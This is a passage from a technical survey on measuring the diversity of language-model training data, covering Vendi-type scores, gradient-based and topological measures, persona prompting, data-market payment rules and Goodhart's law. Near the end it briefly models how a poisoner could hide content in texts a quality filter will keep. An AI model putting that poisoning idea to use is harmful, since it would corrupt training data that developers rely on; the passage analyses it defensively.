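With w = 0.5, s is 0.5 for both corpora. The large eigenvalue is 0.525 and the 19 small ones are 0.025 each. The entropy is −0.525 ln 0.525 − 19 × 0.025 ln 0.025, or about 0.338 + 1.752 = 2.090. Both corpora therefore score exp(2.090), or about 8.1, although one covers a single subject and the other covers 20.

With w = 0.3, the mortgage corpus has one eigenvalue of 0.335 and nineteen of 0.035, giving it a score of 13.4. The encyclopedia corpus has one eigenvalue of 0.715 and nineteen of 0.015, giving it a score of 4.2.

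| Weight of domain (w) | Vendi score, mortgage corpus (1 domain, 20 forms) | Vendi score, encyclopedia corpus (20 domains, 1 form) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 18.8 |

The mean pairwise distance ranks the corpora in the same order. With w = 0.3, it is 0.67 for the mortgage corpus and 0.29 for the encyclopedia corpus.

Real texts don't fit this example exactly, since two mortgage quizzes aren't identical and a quiz is closer to a worksheet than to a letter. But the ranking depends mainly on whether a change of form moves texts further apart than a change of subject does. Even an embedding that ranks the two corpora correctly can be gamed somewhat, because every added form raises the score a little. At w = 0.7, a mortgage corpus would need about 750 equally distinct forms to match the encyclopedia corpus's score of 13.4, which is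 probably more than exist.

Nguyen and Dieng also describe a family of Vendi scores with an adjustable order q:

exp[(1/(1 − q)) ln Σ λᵢ^q].

The usual score is the limit at q = 1. Higher orders give less weight to small eigenvalues, but they don't discount superficial variety in this example. At order 2 and w = 0.3, the mortgage corpus scores 7.4 and the encyclopedia corpus 1.9, and the ranking is the same for any positive order.

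Combining diversity with document scores doesn't help either. Nguyen and Dieng multiply the Vendi score by the average quality of the items, and interpret the result as the effective number of high-quality items. They designed this to choose scientific experiments, such as which molecules to test, but it would be a natural way to grade a corpus. With w = 0.3 and an average document score of 0.8 out of 1, the mortgage corpus would get 10.7. The encyclopedia corpus could get at most 4.2, even with perfect document scores.

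Zhu and colleagues propose DCScore, which treats every text as a category of its own and asks how reliably a simple classifier could assign each text to itself:

DCScore = Σᵢ [exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ)].

The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count. For the two example corpora, the formula reduces to 20 / (1 + 19 exp(−(1 − s)/τ)). With w = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the mortgage corpus scores 19.7 and the encyclopedia corpus 10.3. With τ = 1, they score 1.9 and 1.3. With τ = 0.01, both score 20.0, because any two noticeably different texts then count as entirely distinct.

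Zhu and colleagues' own results show how far apart two "effective numbers" can be. They scored a set of synthetic texts based on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. DCScore was 5,937 and the Vendi score was 11.3. Film reviews are roughly one domain, so it would be a mistake to read 5,937 as a number of subjects. (Adding exact duplicates barely changed either score, so a supplier gains nothing by padding a corpus with copies.)

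### Why the embedding decides the result

The weight w is a property of the embedding model, not the corpus. Developers often train embedding models for search to place questions near the passages that answer them. Each question shares a subject with its passage but differs in form, so such a model should have a high w. A model trained to recognise an author's style would have a low w and would be poor at measuring breadth of subject. General-purpose models fall in between, and their documentation rarely states how they weight subject against form.

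Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that embeddings can reflect meaning, form and style together. That is reasonable for measuring variety of every kind, but someone who wants to know how many subjects a corpus covers gets a score that also reflects form and style. Their comparison of DCScore with human judges gives a small example. In two of four test settings, many of the generated texts began with identical wording. The judges tended to ignore the shared openings and compare the rest, while DCScore included them. Its agreement with the judges was lower in those settings (a rank correlation of about 0.79, against 0.88 and 0.90 in the other two).

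Wettig and colleagues' clusters mostly followed topic, but they came from only one embedding model. A developer can check another model with a few hundred texts by comparing the average similarity of two kinds of pairs: texts on the same subject in different forms, and texts on different subjects in the same form. These averages are the two values of s in the example. If the first average is lower than the second, the measure will tend to rank corpora in the wrong order.

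### Comparing a model's response to the data

Some researchers represent a text by its effect on a language model. Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, adapt a method called Task2Vec. They draw random batches of text from a corpus and fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, on each batch. They then estimate how much each of the model's parameters matters for predicting that batch, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

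f_B = diag( E[∇ log p(x̂ₜ | earlier tokens) ∇ log p(x̂ₜ | earlier tokens)ᵀ] ).

In plain terms, f_B lists the average squared gradient for every parameter, where a gradient gives the direction and size of the change in the model's prediction when the parameter changes. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between batches:

div(D) = E[1 − cos(f_B₁, f_B₂)].

Miranda and colleagues tested the coefficient on an artificial language in which they could set the number of underlying concepts and the size of the vocabulary separately. Adding concepts raised the coefficient, but with diminishing returns. Enlarging the vocabulary also raised it, at a pace they describe as seemingly exponential, even with the number of concepts fixed at five. The vocabulary test comes close to varying surface form while content stays fixed, but a concept here is a pattern of word statistics, not a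 subject in the ordinary sense.

Their results on real corpora suggest the same thing, though less strongly. A collection of patent texts scored 0.158, abstracts from PubMed (a medical database) 0.168, posts from the forum Hacker News 0.201, and C4 0.237. Patents cover subjects as different as drugs and door hinges but follow a rigid form, and only one real corpus in the comparison scored lower. Patents also differ from forum posts in many other ways, so this is at best weak evidence that rigid form lowers the score.

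The coefficient compares batches, so the order of the files can matter. Miranda and colleagues measured a mixture of five datasets in two ways. When every batch contained a blend of all five, the score was 0.217. When each batch came from a single dataset, it was 0.294. By the same logic, thoroughly shuffled mortgage texts would get a fairly low score, since every batch would contain all 20 forms. If a supplier delivered them sorted by form and the developer read batches straight off the disk, the score would probably be higher. (The encyclopedia corpus would gain from sorting by subject, too.)

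Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, propose G-Vendi, which works on individual texts. Their starting point is an approximation: training on example z reduces a model's loss on example z′ roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two loss gradients. Examples with similar gradients teach the model similar things. For an example with input x and output y, they compute

g(x, y) = −∇ log P(y | x) / ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

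with a small model of half a billion parameters, compress the result to 1,024 numbers by random projection, and put the dot products of these vectors into the Vendi formula.

One experiment computes Vendi scores for the same data from embeddings and from gradients. A language model wrote two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. It wrote DiverseReason from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of a person, which influence a problem's setting and wording), and DiversePersona from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. DiverseReason should therefore have more kinds of reasoning, and DiversePersona more topics and phrasings. In samples of 10,000 problems, the embedding-based score was higher for DiversePersona (24.5 against 22.0), while the gradient-based score was higher for DiverseReason (63.2 against 51.9). Models trained on DiverseReason also did better on unfamiliar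 benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the choice of representation can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of form from that of subject, because the personas changed the problems' topics as well as their wording. In a sense the embeddings were accurate, because DiversePersona did cover a broader range of topics, but that breadth did little to improve mathematical reasoning.

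It is unclear whether G-Vendi would resist a corpus of ordinary documents that vary in form. In Jung and colleagues' set-up, the loss covers only the answer to a problem, so the model isn't directly penalised for failing to predict the persona's phrasing in the question. A web page isn't divided into question and answer, so the loss would cover all of it, including headings, greetings and layout. Learning how letters open probably requires different parameter changes from learning how quizzes are numbered, and that difference would raise the score.

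### Noise, length and the number of texts

Random text counts as diverse under several of these measures. Miranda and colleagues computed a coefficient of 0.404 for a corpus of tokens drawn uniformly at random, compared with 0.246 for The Pile, a training corpus with many sources. They reasonably present the random corpus as an upper bound for judging real data, but this means that gibberish scored higher than every real corpus in the comparison. Random words would also score very high on distinct-n until the vocabulary ran out. G-Vendi scales every gradient to the same length, so a garbled document carries as much weight as a good one. Nobody seems to have tested how far garbled documents would raise G-Vendi, but nothing in the formula prevents them from raising it.

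This weakness is easy to overlook because researchers often validate a diversity measure against sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. A measure that rises with noise will do well on this test.

The evidence on length is weaker. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) compared image captions from several models and found that GPT-4o-mini's captions were longer and more detailed than those of an older model, GIT, and also scored as more diverse. Either the length or the detail could explain the higher score. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) includes average text length among its baseline diversity measures, which by definition rates longer texts as more diverse. Distinct-n tends to give longer texts lower scores, because they repeat common words.

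The number of texts also affects the score. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, computed Vendi scores on growing samples of photographs. With cosine similarity, the score had nearly leveled off by 5,000 images, but with a Gaussian kernel, which sets similarity to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), it was still rising at 20,000, about the largest sample that is practical to compute. The order-2 version leveled off with fewer than 10,000 images under both kernels. With a Gaussian kernel, a large narrow corpus could therefore outscore a smaller broad one just because it is larger. The width σ causes a problem much like that of the temperature in DCScore, because if σ is small enough, all distinct texts have almost no similarity to one another.

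### Measures that try to do better

Jalali and colleagues' Conditional Vendi score comes closest to separating subject from form. They designed it for models that respond to prompts, where some of the variety in the outputs comes from the prompts and some from the model. Let K_X be the similarity table for the outputs and K_T the table for the prompts, let ∘ stand for multiplying two tables entry by entry, and let H be the entropy of a table's normalised eigenvalues. Then

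Conditional Vendi = exp( H(K_X ∘ K_T) − H(K_T) ).

One test used generated pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. Some prompts named the animal ("A cow is resting under a tree") and others didn't ("An animal is resting under a tree"). The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of kinds in both cases. The conditional score rose clearly when the prompts didn't name the animal, but only slightly when they did.

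The formula does not require T to be a prompt. A developer could use form labels instead to measure how much variety remains once form is accounted for. In the running example, conditioning on the true form labels ranks the two corpora correctly even with a poor embedding. The mortgage corpus gets a conditional score of exactly 1, whatever w is. The encyclopedia corpus has only one form, so it keeps its ordinary score, which is 4.2 when w = 0.3.

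This depends on labels that distinguish the forms. If a classifier recognises only four formats and puts five of the 20 mortgage forms in each, the mortgage corpus's conditional score rises to 4.3, slightly above the encyclopedia corpus's. Such grouping is likely in practice, as with quizzes and letters in WebOrganizer, and a supplier could look for forms that the labels don't distinguish.

Conditioning can also remove real breadth. A corpus with 20 subjects, each in its own form, would get a conditional score of 1, the same as the mortgage corpus, because the form labels account for all the variety. This would matter less on the open web, where topic and format are close to independent, than in a purchased dataset where, for example, all the medical texts are abstracts and all the legal ones are contracts. Jalali and colleagues name the reliance on high-quality embeddings as a limitation.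 Their score also needs many samples. The untruncated version did not settle within 25,000 image–caption pairs, though a version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues settled before 15,000.

#### Asking a language model to sort the texts

Chen and colleagues drop embeddings and have a language model do the grouping. The model first looks at a few randomly chosen texts and proposes criteria for telling them apart. After 100 rounds of this, it collects the most frequent criteria. It then receives ten texts at a time, sorts them into clusters, gives its reasons and checks the result. Over N = 5,000 such draws, the score is

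D = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ/Sᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the number of clusters in draw i and Sᵢ is the number of texts per cluster. Ten texts in ten clusters give 10/1 = 10, and ten texts in a single cluster give 1/10.

The score depends heavily on the clustering criteria. Ten mortgage texts in five forms would score 0.1 if sorted by subject (one cluster) and 2.5 if sorted by form (five clusters of two). The model chooses the criteria from the data, and Chen and colleagues say it can pick up themes, topics or stylistic variation. In a single-subject corpus, form is the most obvious thing left to sort by. Their experiments give this some support, since asking a generator for different styles and audiences raised the cluster score substantially. It also improved the trained models, so the higher score may have been justified in their setting. A developer interested in breadth could restrict the criteria to subject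 matter, which seems a fairly simple fix.

The small draws hide differences in breadth, and better criteria wouldn't fix this. Ten texts drawn from a corpus with 50 equally common subjects will usually cover about nine of them, for a score between 8 and 9. If the corpus has 5,000 subjects, the ten texts will nearly always be on ten different subjects, for a score of almost 10. A hundredfold increase in breadth therefore usually raises the score by less than two points.

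#### Measuring the shape of the data

PLDiv comes from topological data analysis, the study of how a cloud of points hangs together at different distances. Starting from separate points, let a distance threshold grow, and connect any two points that lie within it. Clusters merge as the threshold rises. Each feature of the cloud, such as a separate cluster, appears at some threshold bᵢ and disappears at a later one dᵢ, and

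PLDiv = ¼ Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ)².

For clusters, this is the same as joining all the texts with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree), adding up the squared lengths of the links and dividing by four. Exact duplicates add nothing, since the link between them has length zero. Squaring also limits the effect of light rewriting, so a thousand rewrites, each 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, add only as much as ten texts at a distance of 1.

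PLDiv also depends on the embedding, so it has the same problem. With embeddings of length 1, two texts with cosine similarity s are at a squared distance of 2(1 − s). Joining the 20 groups of the running example takes 19 links, so PLDiv is 9.5(1 − s). With w = 0.3, PLDiv is 6.65 for the mortgage corpus and 2.85 for the encyclopedia corpus, which puts them in the same wrong order as the Vendi score does. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that PLDiv measures diversity relative to the chosen representation, and recommend it only as one signal among several.

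*Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the measure, reports that PLDiv ranked eight pairs of artificial point clouds as intended, while the Vendi score ranked seven correctly and DCScore three. The intended rankings were based on loops, bridges and nested clusters, and there is no particular reason to expect a broader range of subjects to produce more of these.

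PLDiv also ignores proportions, which may be the more serious fault for a buyer. This is true even with an ideal embedding, which ignores form and places all texts on one subject at the same point, with different subjects at right angles. With such an embedding, a corpus with 50 texts on each of 20 subjects has a PLDiv of 9.5 and a Vendi score of 20. A corpus with 981 texts on mortgages and one on each of the 19 other subjects also has a PLDiv of 9.5, but its Vendi score is about 1.2. If a buyer used PLDiv alone, a supplier could add 19 texts to a mortgage corpus and match the score of a corpus spread evenly over 20 subjects.

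## Where single-domain corpora that look diverse come from

A corpus can look broader than it is even when nobody is trying to fool a scorer. Developers who generate training data with language models often vary the form of the texts on purpose, and may not notice how little the subject matter varies.

### Varying the prompt around the same material

A language model that gets the same request thousands of times tends to give many similar answers. To vary the answers, developers write a template with slots, such as "Explain [point] as a [format] for [reader] in a [tone] voice". They list options for each slot, and a program fills the slots at random. Twenty points about mortgage refinancing, ten formats, ten kinds of reader and five tones give 10,000 different prompts. But only the first list concerns mortgages, so a corpus that uses each prompt once makes the same 20 points 500 times each.

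*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, designed to teach a small model particular grammatical patterns. For each document, a program picked a genre from a prepared list and drew words from the 10,000 most frequent in English (leaving out words like "the"). A larger model then wrote the document around a template for the target pattern. The resulting corpus had a million tokens, but only about 3,000 sentences showed a target pattern. The random words probably did make the subjects more varied, but a measure of vocabulary or genre would mostly reflect the lists the program drew from.

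Other pipelines rewrite existing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* introduces FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens made this way. *BeyondWeb* (2025) points out that the rewriting model doesn't need to supply any knowledge, because it only has to transform its source. The output therefore covers the same subjects as the source pages, so a developer who rewrites a thousand mortgage pages gets texts about mortgages, however many formats they use.

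Varying the form can still be worthwhile. *BeyondWeb* reports that standard methods of generating data bring diminishing returns because their output lacks stylistic variety. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a pipeline that varied the wording, tone and answer format of instructions but left the underlying problems unchanged. Early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models had gained or lost as much as 15 percentage points of accuracy depending on how a question was phrased. The developers trained a later model on a mixture in which 75% of the instructions were varied, and that sensitivity fell by roughly half. They also state that the technique adds no new problems to the dataset, which becomes an issue if someone later counts the variants as new material.

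### How much personas add

Many developers put a persona, such as a nurse or a plumber, in the prompt, hoping to get more varied text. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested how much diversity this adds, using 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 detailed personas from PersonaHub, a large synthetic collection. The researchers also shortened each persona to its first clause, so that one beginning "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy" became "a PR manager". Two models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, answered the prompts with detailed personas, short personas or no persona. In some runs the prompt also set a word limit close to the length of a human answer.

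They scored sets of answers to all 100 prompts, assigning personas to prompts at random. The table gives some of the results for DeepSeek-V3, where personas helped more than with Llama. The compression ratio measures how much a file-compression program can shrink the text, so repetitive text has a high ratio. N-gram diversity extends distinct-n to phrases of several lengths.

| Condition | Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | N-gram diversity (higher is more varied) | Embedding-based similarity (lower is more varied) |
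|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 3.15 | 0.58 |
| Short persona | 2.30 | 3.23 | 0.58 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 3.26 | 0.58 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.29 | 3.32 | 0.54 |
| Detailed persona, word limit | 2.20 | 3.38 | 0.55 |

Personas made the wording slightly more varied but did not change embedding-based similarity. Detailed personas did hardly better than short ones. A word limit with no persona raised n-gram diversity more than a detailed persona did. With Llama, adding detailed personas without a word limit slightly lowered n-gram diversity, from 2.87 to 2.84.

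Most of the variety in these sets comes from having 100 different prompts, so the experiment shows how much personas add to prompts that already differ, but not how different the answers would be if 100 personas all wrote about refinancing. The closest evidence is that DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt under detailed and short personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Some of that similarity is expected, because a short persona is part of a detailed one. But the similarity also tended to be higher for longer prompts (a rank correlation of 0.36), and Kambhatla and colleagues take this to mean that detailed instructions override the persona. If so, a detailed prompt about refinancing would get much the same content from every persona.

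Studies of simulated people support the same conclusion, though they mostly measure answers to questions rather than documents. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models on three tasks, including personality and moral reasoning, and none matched the spread of human answers. Sampling more personas from the same model didn't fix this. In free text, the models kept visible traits such as gender and country but dropped age and social class. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that more complex personas made the models' behaviour less diverse.

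In *Persona Generators* (2026), however, researchers optimised programs to produce varied sets of personas. On two writing tasks, comedy and conflict resolution, texts from the optimised personas had higher average embedding diversity than texts from any of the baselines. So a well-chosen set of personas can produce higher embedding diversity than an arbitrary one. It is harder to tell from embeddings alone whether the texts differed in what they said or in how they said it.

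A control in *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) would help test whether a persona's meaning causes the spread in answers. It replaces the persona's content words with made-up words and keeps the length the same. If the gibberish persona spreads the answers as much as the real one, the meaning can't be the cause.

### Many models, similar content

A developer might instead pool the output of several language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared their embeddings. The answers were similar both within each model and across models, which casts doubt on whether pooling adds much diversity.

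Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, repeated the comparison with 25 separate measures of content and form. They used 18 models and 279 prompts, with at least 30 answers per model to each prompt, and removed explicit instructions about style from the prompts. For each measure they computed

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

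where D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. If N is 1, switching models makes no difference. If N is 0, two models answering the same prompt are as far apart as a random pair.

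For embeddings, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N = 0.719/0.794, or about 0.905. For BLEU, which measures shared phrases, N was only 0.341. N was 0.242 for the use of headings, 0.115 for the way answers open and 0.101 for the way they close. Pooling these models' outputs into a corpus would therefore add a lot of variety in phrasing and layout but much less in content.

The 0.905 probably exaggerates how alike the content is. Random pairs usually answer different prompts, so any two answers to the same prompt look close by comparison. When Qiu and colleagues matched answers sentence by sentence, N fell to 0.805. Sentence matching also agreed better with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, with a rank correlation of 0.606, against 0.417 for embeddings of whole answers. Raters gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 a 3 out of 5.

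In the same study, the embedding similarity of two answers was barely related to whether both used lists (a correlation of 0.139) and unrelated to whether both used headings (−0.020). Two other embedding models gave similar results. Adding headings and bullet points to mortgage texts may therefore do little to increase their diversity as measured by embeddings. Similarity in the mix of parts of speech correlated with embedding similarity at above 0.5, though some of this could be because answers with similar content also use similar grammar. Turning an encyclopedia entry into a letter changes its grammar as well as its layout, so it may increase measured diversity more than formatting alone.

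Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had a dozen models answer questions that people had already answered. Models fine-tuned on answers from several sources were better at predicting human text than models fine-tuned on answers from a single source. The synthetic answers were still less varied than the human ones, scoring 79.60 against 89.15 on a self-BLEU scale where higher means more varied. Length may explain part of that gap, since the synthetic answers were about three times as long and had more room for stock phrases. The gap in semantic diversity was small, at 0.9507 against 0.9713.

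How a developer asks for the data may matter as much as the choice of model. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that asking for 20 samples per prompt instead of one lowered the average similarity between samples by 22–28%, probably because the model had its earlier samples in context. In *Invent a Dataset* (2026), Singh, Djurisic and colleagues found that when they asked for medical questions and answers one at a time, diversity, measured by DCScore, almost vanished for every model they tried.

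Singh and colleagues also report that asking for a particular tone or output format cut diversity by 15–22% for all the outside models they tested. This is weak evidence that requests about form narrow the content. Each request imposed its format on the whole dataset, so the texts came to share a layout, which may have lowered an embedding-based diversity score even if the content didn't narrow. The researchers also work for Adaption, which sells a competing generator.

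### Paying suppliers for data

Suppliers have a financial reason to create this kind of corpus deliberately. They already sell datasets on online marketplaces such as AWS Data Exchange and Snowflake, and data costs almost nothing to copy, as Zhang, Bi and colleagues note in *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024). To get paid more for the same information, a supplier can list it twice, split it among accounts that look like separate suppliers, or submit rewrites of it as new items.

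A buyer who pays for every text that scores above a threshold can stop plain copying by removing duplicates. But rewritten copies may get past that check, and a supplier can get around any limit on sales per supplier by opening extra accounts. If the buyer keeps only the top-scoring fraction of texts, high-scoring rewrites also push out other suppliers' texts.

Another approach is to pay suppliers for how much their data improves a trained model. The fifth version of a mortgage article should then earn only what it adds to the other four, which may be close to nothing. Dividing the credit is hard when several suppliers' data overlap.

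The standard answer is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the suppliers arrive in a random order and that the buyer retrains the model after each arrival. A supplier's Shapley value is the average improvement at the moment they arrive, taken over all possible orders. If there are M suppliers and G(T) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of group T, supplier m receives

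Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ G(T with m) − G(T) ],

summed over every group T that doesn't include m.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) shows how sellers can exploit this rule by copying data. Suppose sellers A and B have identical data, and either dataset alone would earn the full payment of 1. The seller who comes first provides the whole improvement, leaving nothing for the second to add. Each seller comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2.

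Now A lists a copy under another name. Each of the three identical listings comes first in a third of the orders, so A, who owns two of them, gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. The model is no better than before and the buyer pays the same total, so A's entire gain comes from B's share. With ten listings, A would get 10/11. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also require robustness to replication, which means that an original and all its copies together earn no more than the original did alone, give or take a small allowance.

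### Payment rules that resist copying

One simple rule, called "leave-one-out", pays each seller the amount by which accuracy would fall without their data. Copying is never profitable under this rule, because removing one copy doesn't lower accuracy while another remains. But the rule also pays A and B nothing in the original example, where neither has cheated, because each one's data is redundant given the other's. A malicious seller could also reduce a rival's payment to zero by listing a copy of the rival's data.

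The Banzhaf value averages a seller's contribution over all possible groups of other sellers, weighting each group equally. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) compared it with the Shapley value in markets with diminishing returns, where new data adds less value the more data there already is. They proved that when a seller copies their data once, their total never falls under Shapley and never changes under Banzhaf.

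Their worked example has three sellers. One of them contributes 3 alone, 2 on average when one other seller is already present, and 1 when both are. Shapley weights these cases equally, so the seller gets (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. After the seller makes a copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the seller's total rises to 7/3. The Banzhaf weights stay at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the total is 2 both before and after. Under Han and colleagues' formula for further copies, a second copy would cut the Banzhaf total to 1.5.

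A drawback of the Banzhaf value is that the payments don't have to add up to the money available. In the example of the two identical sellers, A and B start with 1/2 each. After A makes a copy, each of the three listings gets 1/4. A still gets 1/2 in total, but B loses half their pay without doing anything, and a quarter of the money is left over. If the marketplace scales the payments up to use all the money, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, the same as under Shapley.

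### Split accounts and rewrites

A supplier can also gain from extra accounts without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example where two suppliers' data are worthless separately and worth 1 together. The Shapley value gives each supplier 1/2. If one supplier splits their data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, so that supplier collects 2/3. Therefore, no rule that pays each visible account its exact Shapley value can make splitting unprofitable in every case.

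Burnat and Davidson's remedy, which they call a quotient mechanism, is to set payments for groups of related records rather than for individual accounts. The marketplace groups records using evidence that they belong together, such as matching fingerprints, similar embeddings or a shared source. It then replaces each group with a standard representative, computes the group's value, and divides the payment among the accounts in the group.

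The test used a simulated market with eight suppliers, each holding 60 examples for a classification task. The table shows a dishonest supplier's pay divided by what that supplier would have earned honestly, so a value of 1 means the supplier gained nothing by cheating.

| Payment rule | Data split across three accounts | Near-copies spread across accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
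| Equal pay per record | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf, not scaled up | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Quotient Shapley, grouping by similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Quotient Shapley, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Grouping by similarity stopped the near-copies but didn't stop a supplier from dividing distinct records among three accounts. Those records aren't unusually similar, so the marketplace has to find their common owner another way, such as by checking identities. The mechanism also protects only the payments, so the copies still get extra weight in training if the developer trains a model on everything the suppliers submitted.

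The near-copies in these experiments were easy to recognise. Burnat and Davidson made them by adding a little random noise to the numbers that represent each record, whereas a supplier who rewrote an article as a quiz would change it far more. In a test on news texts, their noisy copies had a similarity of about 0.92 to the originals, so a cut-off of 0.95 missed them. But in their simulations the lowest safe cut-off was about 0.84, because below that, chains of loosely similar records began to link honest suppliers.

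That leaves a fairly narrow range, and a mortgage quiz and a mortgage letter with the same information could easily fall outside it. Loosening the cut-off can also make splitting more profitable. In the first simulated market, a cut-off of 0.85 raised the gain from splitting to 1.84, compared with 1.60 under ordinary Shapley, because the mechanism grouped unrelated suppliers together and the dishonest one claimed a share for each account.

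### What real suppliers have done

There is little evidence that real suppliers write for quality scores. Agarwal and colleagues and Han and colleagues analyse mathematical models of markets, and Burnat and Davidson simulate suppliers. Their results show that certain kinds of cheating would benefit suppliers under certain rules, but they don't document a commercial vendor, data-sharing network or web publisher tailoring text to a scorer.

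Several of the ingredients are well established, though. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's Wikipedia-style experiment showed that rewriting a page can get it past a filter. Developers also openly use scores as targets, as RePro's did when judging their rewriting model.

Vendors have begun to advertise with such scores too. Singh and colleagues report that Adaption's generator earned 7.90 out of 10 for quality from an LLM rater, against 6.76 for the next best model, and a DCScore about 19% higher than any rival's. A company that advertises these scores has a reason to raise them, though that isn't evidence that Adaption tailored its data to the measures. The company also tested the data by fine-tuning models on it. In one test, the model trained on Adaption's data ranked first for 54% of the prompts, but Adaption chose the prompts and another LLM ranked the answers.

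A supplier could easily go further. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is public, so anyone can score their drafts, revise the ones that fail and send only the ones that pass. A network that paid its members by such a score would encourage this. Unless they want to influence what models learn, web publishers have less reason to do it, because crawlers don't pay them.

This kind of tailoring would be hard to prove from the texts alone. A page revised repeatedly to raise its classifier score can look just like one written naturally in that style. A buyer who audits each supplier separately has a better chance, because the audit may show one supplier's scores rising while its subjects stay the same.

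## Goodhart's law: what happens when data are selected or written for a high score

Charles Goodhart stated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. This principle, known as Goodhart's law, applies to a data-quality score both when a developer keeps only the top-scoring tenth of a crawl and when a supplier revises drafts until a classifier accepts them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this breakdown.

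Their basic model describes a data filter. Someone has a goal G that they can't observe, so they use a metric M instead, pick a cut-off c, and keep every item with M ≥ c. In data selection, the items are documents, G is a document's value as training data, and M is its score.

### Four ways a score can fail

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the score. No score matches a document's value exactly, so selecting the top-scoring documents favors those whose scores are too high as well as those that are good. Such errors probably explain why the FineWeb-Edu classifier accepted the pages that Llama had graded just below the cut-off. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact metric.

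Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between score and value changes at the extremes. Suppose longer explanations tend to be better among ordinary web pages, and a scorer learns to reward length. That does little harm near the middle of the range, but the longest pages may be chat logs and parts catalogues, and a strict filter would select them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. Extremal Goodhart probably occurred in the CQF experiments in which the harshest filters moved the selected data away from the reference set.

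Causal Goodhart occurs when the developer changes documents instead of choosing among them. Suppose careful authors tend to check their facts and use headings. Selecting pages with headings would then yield more accurate pages. Having a language model add headings to every page would also raise the scores, but it would not make the pages more accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant call an intervention that affects only the metric "metric manipulation". The Wikipedia-style rewrites come close to metric manipulation, unless the new style helps a model learn.

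Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. When the buyer created those goals by offering a reward, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A supplier paid per accepted text has a similar incentive to produce whatever the scorer accepts.

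The model is slightly different for a malicious poisoner. Let the buyer's score be M = G + X, where X is anything that raises the score without adding value, such as a textbook-like tone. The poisoner inserts content into texts with a high X. That content need not be related to the score across the whole pool, as long as it appears in texts that the buyer's filter will keep.

These mechanisms often occur together. In a single document, a supplier who tailors mortgage texts to a classifier may exploit the classifier's random errors, use a kind of text that was rare in its training examples, and change the layout without changing the content.

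### How much value a high score buys

Suppose score = value + error, where value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring document out of 100 has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

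Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that score is value. When both terms have mean 0, it reduces to

expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winning document has an expected value of about 1.8, and the other half of its score is luck. Selecting on value directly would give a document worth 2.5 on average.

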